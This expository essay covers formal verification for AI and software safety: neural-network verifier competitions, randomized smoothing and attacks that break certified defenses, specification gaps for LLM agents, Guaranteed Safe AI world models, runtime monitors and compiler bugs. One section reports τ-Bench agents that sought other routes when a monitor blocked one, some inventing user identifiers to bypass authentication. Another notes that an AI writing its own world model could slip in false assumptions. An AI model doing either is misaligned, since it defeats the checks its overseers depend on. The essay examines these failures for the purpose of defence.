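In 2017 some ACAS Xu queries took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. A failure is useful too, because the verifier produces an encounter in which the network gives the forbidden answer.

The competition covers a much wider range of networks and properties than this one system:

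| Problem set | Parameters per network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its rewordings gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Required or forbidden advice in a range of encounters |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when each value moves by up to 1/255 |
| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | Small changes in sensor data have limited effects, and estimates move in the expected direction |
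| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings break physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label when values change slightly |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when anything from one pixel to the whole image changes slightly |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like most leading verifiers, it starts by computing a range of possible values for each node and carrying these ranges forward through the network, rather than with exact cases. In the two-node example, each node lies between 0 and 1, so the computed output range is 0 to 2, which is too wide to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the inputs into positive and negative, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 1 in both halves. Graphics processors can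 handle thousands of such splits at once.

The 94 percent success rate applies to problems selected with verifiers in mind. The transformer problems use networks cut down to two or three layers so that verification might succeed, and these networks label only about 60 percent of images correctly. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some networks with tens of millions of parameters have only two or five inputs, so the verifier has little space to search. Large language models have thousands of inputs and, since GPT-3 in 2020, often more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16.

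Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained specifically to be provable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one network labels 83.54 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that 66.04 percent are both correct and robust for ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, a change that many people would still overlook, the figures for a network of the same design fall to 57.19 and 35.49 percent. Ordinary networks without such proofs label well over 90 percent correctly. For most uses, a developer who wants the certificate has to accept many more errors on ordinary inputs.

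Verifiers also make mistakes. The organizers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers as incorrect, 94 from the verifier in fourth place, and 955 from a newcomer with a late bug in the way it wrote out counterexamples. A wrong "proved" is harder to detect than a wrong "violated", which must come with an example that anyone can run. One set of test problems in the previous year's contest therefore contained only false properties with well-hidden violations. As Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, explain, a verifier that claims to prove one of them probably has a bug. One entrant in both years, SobolBox, reports that a property holds when sampling and optimization turn up no violation, and its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof. (Rounding errors can also make a verified network misbehave.)

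### Certificates from random noise

Another method, randomized smoothing, gives certificates for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the version that people now use. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The smoothed classifier outputs the most common label.

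Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

of the original. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

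The formula comes from finding the largest effect a move of length *d* could have. The move amounts to *d*/σ standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and perpendicular to the move, so Φ⁻¹(*p*A) falls by *d*/σ and Φ⁻¹(*p*B) rises by the same amount. The label can change only once these two values meet, which happens when 2*d*/σ equals their original difference. Solving for *d* gives *R*.

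If σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.99 and *p*B = 0.01, then *R* = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. No attacker can change the label by moving the image less than 1.16. Nobody can compute *p*A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1 percent chance that a certificate would be wrong.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Changing one value from 0 to 1 moves the image by a distance of 1, which is inside the certified radius. Brightening the whole image by one percent of the scale moves it by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, which is far outside. Few people would notice either change. The certificate leaves out many changes that nobody could see because it is based on the distance between lists of numbers, not on how similar two pictures look to people.

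### Certificates for wrong answers

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking Certified Defenses*, used this difference to attack certified classifiers. They started with an image that the classifier labeled correctly and searched for a change that would produce a wrong label. Unlike earlier attackers, they allowed the total change to be large, but required it to be smooth and similar in all three colors, so that it looked like a faint shadow or a slight change in the light. They also searched for images on which the classifier would be confidently wrong even after noise was added. The certificate program then issued a radius for the wrong label, often as large as the radii for ordinary photographs. The attack worked on smoothed classifiers and on networks trained for verification by ranges.

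These certificates were all true. A certificate establishes that images near a given image get the same label as that image, and the images near each altered image did get the same wrong label. The altered image lay well outside the radius around the original. A certificate is therefore useful to someone who already knows that the starting image has the right label, such as an engineer measuring a classifier's robustness on labeled test data. It is much less useful to someone who receives an image from a stranger and wants to know whether to trust the label, although that person is the most likely to be under attack.

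Some researchers have responded by writing specifications for changes that occur in the world, since they could not solve the problem by correcting the theorem. Two of the VNN-COMP problem sets take this approach. One tests whether a classifier of handwritten digits still works when a second network slants the digits in realistic ways. The proof then covers the images that the second network can produce, and someone has to check that these resemble real slanted handwriting. The other covers a camera that moves slightly in a room, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. These specifications are closer to what people care about, but each covers one kind of change, and an attacker can choose another. Much certified training still uses the original definition, which limits the change in each value.

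### Why harmful text has no comparable formula

Experts can define bad advice for an aircraft in terms of distance and speed. For images, a small numerical distance guarantees that two pictures look alike, though many pictures that look alike are far apart. For text, no one has found a measure of distance under which everything close to a harmless answer is also harmless. Removing one word from "Never mix bleach with ammonia" makes it dangerous, while two sets of instructions for making a poison can share hardly any words.

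Harm also depends on facts outside the text, such as why someone is asking, as in Vassilev's example of the question about bank encryption. A user can also ask several harmless questions and combine the answers into something harmful. A formula about a single output cannot refer to the user's intentions or to the answers they will get later.

The sentence filters in VNN-COMP show how far current methods get. They screen questions to chatbots, for instance to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Researchers took such a question and generated rewordings of it, some with a language model. They used another network, Sentence-BERT, to turn each rewording into a list of numbers, which they reduced to 30 and treated as a point. They then drew the smallest box containing all these points and asked verifiers to prove that the filter labels every point in the box correctly.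 A proof therefore covers the rewordings the researchers generated and any others whose points fall in the box. It does not cover Sentence-BERT, which determines where those points fall, or the chatbot's reply.

Developers could define harmful text as whatever a trained classifier labels harmful. This gives them a formula, but proving that a chatbot never produces text with that label rules out harmful text only to the extent that the classifier is accurate, and the classifier is another neural network with no specification of its own. The same problem arose with images of stop signs, though people disagree more about which text is harmful than about which images show stop signs.

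### Rules for agents

Language model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are in some ways easier to specify than chatbots, because calling a payment service is a definite event, unlike giving bad advice. People still have to translate what they want into formal rules, and many researchers now use a language model to do this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents, identifies this translation as the main bottleneck.

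The Planetarium benchmark tests how well models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language called PDDL. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote well-formed PDDL 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training got the meaning right 34.2 percent of the time. A program that checks only the form of a translation would therefore accept nearly all of GPT-4o's output, although about three-quarters of it describes a different problem.

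Suppose, for example, that a company wants its agent to get approval before every payment. A translator might write this as "no payment occurs until an approval has occurred", which is a valid formula in temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. An agent that gets one approval and then makes fifty payments satisfies this formula. A verifier would report that the agent obeys the rule, and the manager who asked for the rule would believe that someone had approved every payment.

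The benchmark figures probably overstate the problem for current models, which are much stronger than GPT-4o. They also concern planning problems, not safety rules. Some tools prompt the user to clarify an ambiguous requirement, or break it into simpler parts. Still, Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10 percent on open-ended tasks. That rate would be tolerable in a first draft that an expert reviews, but not in a rule that people rely on because a machine has verified it.

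Correct rules about single actions do not necessarily make a whole task safe either. One study in the review used τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which agents must follow a company's policies. A monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After the monitor blocked one route, the agents looked for others, and some invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check.

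Repeated attempts partly explain this. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions in a task and a monitor catches each with a probability of 94 percent, independently of the others, at least one gets through in 46 percent of tasks. An agent that keeps trying new routes makes more attempts and picks routes the monitor handles badly. The 5 percent figure also counts unfinished tasks as failures, so an agent that did nothing would score zero without breaking any rules. The figure therefore does not mean that 95 percent of tasks ended in harm.

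The evidence behind these numbers is weak. Dantas and colleagues rated it with GRADE, a system from medicine, and gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The τ-Bench result comes from a single study. A repeat of their search also found ten eligible papers that the original had missed.

### Rules that exclude one harm

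The same review contains the best evidence for formal rules. Agent-C, a system from 2025, uses a logic solver to check rules about sequences of actions while the model is still writing its next tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one blocked. With Agent-C, GPT-5's conformance to the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4 to 100 percent. GPT-5 also completed more tasks, 70.6 percent compared with 66.1, which shows that strict enforcement does not have to make an agent useless. However, the 100 percent covers only the rules that people had written, and the tests covered a narrow set of tasks.

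This supports a more modest use of specifications. People can write a formula for "the agent never commits more than 2,000 euros", as in the payment contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, and rule out that harm completely within the model, although nobody can write one for "the agent does no harm". Such a rule is short enough for the people who want it to read and dispute. Many real systems break even simple rules. AgentProof, a program that checks an agent's workflow before anyone runs it, detected violations of a rule requiring human approval at certain points in 55 percent of the 18 workflows it checked. It takes less than a second on workflows with up to 5,000 steps, so there is little reason not to run it.

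The WPA2 proof also covered only a partial specification, and it was still useful after KRACK. Because the attack revealed neither the password nor the session key, users did not have to change their passwords, and manufacturers could fix the problem with a patch that still worked with unpatched devices. The mistake was assuming that a proof about the key also covered everything the key was supposed to protect.

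The main objection to partial rules is that they shift harm elsewhere, as happened when the τ-Bench agents invented identifiers. This is a reason to write rules about outcomes where possible, rather than the steps that lead to them. A false identifier may be enough to satisfy the rule "The agent must authenticate the user before opening an account". But if the payment system enforces the rule "Money leaves an account only for payees that the owner has registered", an invented identifier will not get around it. Outcome rules work for money, files, network connections and physical movement because some part of the system has to carry out the harmful act and can block it. They do not work for bad medical advice, which causes harm when someone reads and believes it.

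## The world model: do the assumptions hold where the system runs?

Even if a specification describes exactly the harm people fear, a correct proof that the system meets it can fail to protect them if the world model is wrong about the environment where the system runs. This can happen even with a cryptographic protocol of only three messages.

### A dishonest participant

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published the protocol in 1978. It lets two people on a network, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they hold and which decrypts it. If they already know each other's public keys, the protocol runs as follows:

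1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, *N*A, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob replies with *N*A and a fresh random number of his own, *N*B, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice returns *N*B, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when *N*A comes back, Alice concludes that Bob is answering. Only Alice can read the second message, so Bob concludes the same about her when he receives *N*B.

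In 1989, Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham introduced a logic, called BAN after their initials, for deriving what the participants in a protocol are entitled to believe. They derived that in this protocol, if the public keys are up to date, Alice and Bob each come to believe that they share the two secret numbers with the other. BAN logic allows for an intruder who intercepts and alters messages, but it assumes that the participants are honest. Burrows and his colleagues said that they had not tried to deal with an untrustworthy participant.

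Gavin Lowe showed in 1995 that a dishonest participant could impersonate another participant. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Ivan, who has an ordinary account on the network. Ivan decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it with Bob's key and sends it to Bob in Alice's name. Bob answers with *N*A and *N*B, encrypted with Alice's key. Ivan can't read this, so he passes it on to Alice. She recognizes *N*A, takes the message for Ivan's reply, and returns *N*B encrypted with Ivan's key. Ivan now knows *N*B and sends it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank, Ivan can order a transfer from her account.

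The 1989 derivation still holds for honest participants. The specification was also the right one, unlike in the Wi-Fi case, because Bob wanted to know whether he was talking to Alice. The assumption that all participants are honest failed. It was reasonable for colleagues on one organization's network in the 1970s, but not for strangers on the internet. Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice, who expects a reply from Ivan, notices that Bob wrote it. He then checked the repaired protocol in a model that included a dishonest participant and found no attack.

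### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of powerful AI systems should have to state their assumptions about the world, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They consider testing alone inadequate, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures has since helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

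A Guaranteed Safe AI system needs a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. This guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, a proved upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computing time.

In the formal definition, the AI system is a policy π, a rule for choosing actions from past observations and actions. The world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, since the modeler may not know the exact probabilities. The specification assigns the pair (π, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt, and the verifier *V* computes or estimates this number. The system qualifies if *V*(π,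 *m*) lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have the public set this range through deliberation.

Under this definition, the verifier receives the world model *m* as an input and cannot check whether it matches the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore separately require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, if feasible by allowing for more than can really happen. Calculation alone cannot establish that a model meets this requirement. A guarantee that a system is 99.99 percent safe holds only if the world behaves as *m* allows, so the figure does not include the risk that *m* is wrong.

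Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in training data and code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, compared with models people made | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
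| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts audit in full | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by outputs |
| 5 | None; the property holds in every possible world | Formulas that AI assembles from parts people audit | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
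| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

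They say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But a high level in one column cannot make up for a low level in another. The warehouse robot has a level 10 verifier, because its proof fits in a paragraph, and it still hits someone on a wet floor.

Engineers can write a world model by hand for an aircraft controller, but probably not for an economy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can read, or learning it from data. Learned models, however, tend to make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. To handle human behavior, they propose that the world model include everything a person might do, and that the verifier show the system is safe in every case.

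The engineers assumed in their proof that people stand still. Suppose instead that a person may walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop, during which the person can cover 1.8 metres, so it must brake when someone is 1.4 + 1.8 = 3.2 metres away. With this assumption, the engineers don't have to predict where anyone will go, but the robot stops much more often, and the specification is weaker because a person can still walk into a stationary robot.

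### A safe distance between cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. One of its rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* that of the front car. The rear car takes *ρ* seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. (If the result is negative, the rule requires no gap.)

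Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 5 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². Then *d* = 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres. A car that keeps this distance never hits the car in front, however suddenly its driver brakes, as long as the assumptions hold. If one of them fails, a car that believes it is 29.35 metres behind can crash:

| Departure from the world model | Distance needed | Actual distance | Speed at impact |
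|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 m | 29.4 m | No impact |
| Sensors overstate the distance by 10 percent | 29.4 m | 26.7 m | 19 km/h |
| The car takes 0.8 s to respond | 38.3 m | 29.4 m | 34 km/h |
| The rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 29.4 m | 34 km/h |
| The front car hits a stationary truck and stops dead | 54.4 m | 29.4 m | 57 km/h |

This list omits slippery roads because they are less dangerous here than they seem. If both cars can brake at only 2 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of just 20.5 metres, since the front car also takes longer to stop. The danger comes from a difference in braking between the two cars, such as when the rear one has worn brakes. An engineer who checked only the road's grip would raise a false alarm on snow and miss the worn brakes on a dry day.

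Perception is harder to deal with than braking. The rule applies to the distances that the car's sensors and neural networks estimate, and if they miss a vehicle entirely, there is no distance to check. Nobody can write a formula for "recognizes every vehicle", but Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can often still formalize safety for the whole car. The proof then depends on assumptions that tests have to support, for instance that the car detects every vehicle within 100 metres and misjudges distances by at most 10 percent.

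The engineers could make weaker assumptions. If they allow for a response time of 0.8 seconds, a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² and a front car that stops instantly, the rule requires a gap of 75 metres at 72 km/h. In city traffic, other drivers would keep moving into that gap.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon build adequate world models for the threats that matter most. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had verified its software with a tool called PropCheck. Their results covered bugs in the program, but not the physical process of landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software.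 On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40 percent.

For harmful DNA, Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a human body together over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single minimal cell with two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model would also need data on the body's initial state. Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. For misinformation, it is unclear whose mind the model should include, since the recipient of a chatbot's answer can post it anywhere.

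One reader of Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a proposal nobody made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson's objection does not apply to these, because a machine can compare an order with a list without simulating a body, although a new pathogen would not be on the list. But their paper also gives a more ambitious example, an AI agent that uses a model of how molecular structures cause disease to verify whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a bound. Dickson's objection is strong against that agent. He also claims that advocates mostly want guarantees of zero failures, although the definition of Guaranteed Safe AI accepts bounds on probability.

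Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views. He maintains a widely used library for testing software and says he likes formal verification. But he argues that if you prove a system safe relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because you still have to convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed the threats directly and explained why each would or would not be a problem.

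Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Stating a problem as an explicit assumption can also make it easier to handle. A list of threats to the robot might include "slippery floor", but the proof depends on a braking rate, which a technician can measure. The engineers couldn't learn from the proof that pallets leak, however, so they need Hatfield-Dodds's list as well.

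They also reply, less convincingly, that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only the plan it chooses, while a verifier has to cover every plan.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, first replied to Dickson by extending the gatekeeper's answer to the halting problem to physical systems, arguing that engineers can design these, too, so that their safety is provable. This works for locks, chips and braking programs, but not for human bodies, which nobody designed. It is also easier to design a program that resists attack than one that cannot harm anything else. To prove that a program cannot cause harm, engineers would need a model of everything it might affect, including, for example, a stranger's database with an undiscovered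 bug that a series of ordinary requests could trigger.

Omohundro also rejected Dickson's claim that the natural sciences lack complete rules. He argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe all everyday phenomena, up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10. Others in the discussion replied that engineers cannot calculate most things from those laws, so they use a different approximation for each kind of problem and fill the gaps with measurements. No one, they added, has worked out in detail how water freezes from quantum field theory alone. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, a verifier would still need a tractable model and data on the initial state. Dalrymple and colleagues list the immense computation required as one of the main challenges for physics-based models.

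His third reply was that an untrusted AI can design a system and prove it safe, because the proof is easy to check. This removes much of the labor that has kept formal methods rare. But the check confirms only that the design is safe in the model. If the AI also wrote the model, it could include a false assumption, by mistake or on purpose, and the proof would still pass. People therefore have to read the model even if they never read the proof.

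Omohundro said he focuses on infrastructure, meaning software without security holes, sound cryptography and hardware that does not leak signals. Dickson's hardest cases are bodies, brains and public opinion. World models are most accurate for things people built, because engineers can consult the design and change whatever they can't model. The case for guarantees is good for such systems, and Dickson's examples do little to weaken it. But he is right that nobody has a model good enough to support a proof about the effects of a new virus or a chatbot's advice.

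### Monitoring the assumptions

A system can also check its world model while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to have runtime monitors, programs that detect signs that an assumption is failing. When that happens, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The backup has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions.

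The main controller relies on assumptions W, and the backup relies on weaker assumptions W′. To prove the whole system safe, engineers must show that the main controller is safe while W holds, that the monitor detects any failure of W in time, and that the backup is safe from then on if W′ holds. The system's safety then no longer depends on W, which is an improvement, but it still depends on W′ and on the monitor.

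It can be difficult to detect a failed assumption in time. Suppose the robot has a monitor that measures how fast it slows down. On the wet floor, the monitor detects the weak braking 0.1 seconds after the brakes engage, when the robot is moving at 1.9 m/s and the person is 0.9 metres away. To stop in that distance, the robot would have to brake at about 2 m/s², but the floor allows only 1 m/s², so the detection comes too late. An hourly brake test in an empty aisle would have revealed the weak braking while the robot still had time to slow down.

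Monitors also miss failures that produce no unusual observations. If the distance sensor fails to detect a person, a monitor that relies on the same sensor will miss them too. In Lowe's attack, Bob receives the same messages he would receive from Alice, so a monitor on his computer would find nothing wrong. Engineers also write monitors for the assumptions they know they have made. A general check for surprising observations can catch violations of some other assumptions, but only if they affect something the system measures.

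Some assumptions gradually become false, such as those about how close warehouse staff come to the robots. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. This gives the assumptions less time to become false, provided that someone updates the world model before each new verification.

### Money recorded and money spent

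Monitoring helps least when the harm is immediate and hard to undo. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that detecting a violation afterwards cannot restore a guarantee that had to hold at every moment. For payments, they instead design the system so that the record always covers what can happen in the world.

The contract limits an agent to spending 2,000 euros, but the proofs are about a ledger, not the bank account of the family that hired the agent. The obvious design is to record each expense when its receipt arrives, but this would let the agent send three payments of 900 euros before the first receipt. Each payment would appear to be within the limit because the ledger would still show zero spending, and the family would owe 2,700 euros.

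So the software first records the most that a payment could cost, and only then asks the payment provider to issue an instruction with that limit, such as a single-use virtual card. For every payment, this should ensure that

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount recorded

The total charged across all payments is at most the total recorded, which the proofs show is at most 2,000 euros. The limit also covers charges that arrive after the contract has ended, because the ledger reserved the money in advance.

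The second inequality depends on software that the parties can verify and that alone can issue payments. If the agent could reach the account directly, it could spend money that the ledger never recorded, so only the program that checks the proofs may hold the payment credentials.

The first inequality depends on the provider, whose systems the parties did not build. If the provider let merchants exceed a limit by 10 percent, the family could pay 2,200 euros while the ledger showed 2,000. The software could record each limit plus 10 percent, which would hold the agent's limits to about 1,818 euros in total, but someone would have to know about the tolerance first. Hotel bookings have a similar weakness, because a digital signature shows that a confirmation came from the booking service but not that the hotel will keep the room.

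Ciliberto and colleagues propose listing every such assumption before the parties sign. The list records each assumption as proved, assigned to a responsible party, mitigated, or accepted as a risk. A provider that promises to refund overcharges has accepted responsibility for them, but its promise is not evidence that they won't happen. The list makes Hatfield-Dodds's point concrete by showing where the problem has moved. For payments, it has moved from an agent nobody can inspect to a limit that a provider can enforce and an auditor can test. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested the arrangement in practice.

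### What became of the UK programme

The Safeguarded AI programme, run by the British government funding body the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest effort so far to put the idea behind Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper, a system that verifies the AI's proposals before they take effect.

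In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains why the plan changed. Ammann directs the programme and is another co-author of the framework. AI had progressed faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the machine learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for modeling and verification. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build secure software, hardware and infrastructure.

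It has started with cybersecurity. Ammann says the need is urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computers, and that the field offers an unusually good opportunity to extend what formal methods can do. She does not say that ARIA gave up on modeling the physical world. Still, people built nearly everything a cybersecurity model has to describe, so Dickson's objections have less force there than in biology.

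The programme still intends to extend to energy grids, transport and medical devices. For some of these, it has in mind a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering all three. It is also funding mathematical languages that can describe software, physical processes and chance in one model, including uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. In fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

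Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in models they did not write. She also raises a difficulty for anyone who receives a proof from another organization, such as a regulator reviewing a company's safety case. They need good reason to believe that the proof is about the system they are assessing.

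## From the proved design to the running program

Even when everyone is honest, a proof can be about a different system from the one that runs. Engineers often prove a property of a design, ask a programmer to write code that follows it, and run the compiled result. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes the gap between design and program in Raft, a protocol that lets several servers agree on the order of commands. Raft has a formal specification, and without one its programmers would have made many more mistakes. But they still had to write the working code by hand, and that code relies on assumptions missing from the specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a reason to stress this gap, but people who write proofs take it just as seriously and have a method for closing it.

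### Refinement

The method, refinement, links the design to the machine code with further proofs. A program refines a design if everything the program can do is something the design allows. Call a complete sequence of visible events, such as sensor readings and brake commands, a behavior, and write B(*X*) for the set of all behaviors of *X*. Engineers then prove that

B(machine code) ⊆ B(source code) ⊆ B(design)

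where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. If no behavior of the design leads to a collision, no behavior of the machine code does either. Engineers can therefore prove the hard property once, about a short design, and never have to restate it in terms of processor registers.

Nobody can list all the behaviors, so engineers prove refinement one step at a time. They define which program states correspond to which design states and show that the two start in corresponding states. Then they show that whenever the program takes a step, the design can take zero or more steps with the same visible events and end in a corresponding state. As with an invariant, this means the two stay in correspondence however long the program runs.

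The warehouse robot's design sends the stop order as soon as the distance falls to 1.5 metres. Suppose the programmer writes a loop that reads the sensor ten times a second. At 2 m/s the robot moves 0.2 metres between readings, so the order may go out when the person is only 1.3 metres away. The robot needs 1.4 metres to stop, so it would then hit the person at about 0.6 m/s. The design has no such delay, so the refinement proof fails and the engineers discover the mistake. The programmer can fix it by making the program order a stop at 1.7 metres, if people are in view from that distance.

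Refinement does not preserve every property. If a design lets a server answer a login attempt with any eight-digit number, a program that always answers with the user's eight-digit password meets the design but reveals the password. Engineers who need secrecy have to prove it separately for the program or use a stricter kind of refinement that preserves it.

Each proof in the chain shortens the list of things people have to trust:

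| Subject of the proof | What remains in the trusted base |
|---|---|
| Design | The programmer's translation into code, the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware |
| Source code | The formal definition of the programming language, the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware |
| Source code, with a verified compiler | The formal definitions of the source and machine languages, unproved parts of the compiler, libraries, operating system and hardware |
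| Machine code | The formal models of the processor and operating system, and the real ones' agreement with them |

The proof checker belongs in every row. In practice, the boundaries are less clear than in the table, because a proof about source code may cover some libraries and not others.

### Random programs for C compilers

A compiler is hard to trust because it is large and complicated, rewriting programs extensively to make them faster. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces does only what the source program allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, and the effort such proofs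 require limits how much software anyone verifies.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested whether the proof made a difference. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and used it for three years. They compiled each test program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. This works only if each test program has exactly one correct output, which is hard to arrange in C. The language standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined, and for another 52 it lets the compiler choose among several results. Csmith had to generate programs whose output depended on none of these.

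Yang and colleagues found that every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They reported more than 325 bugs, including 25 in the widely used compiler GCC that its developers classified as serious enough to block a release. The version of GCC in one edition of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a short function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it returned true.

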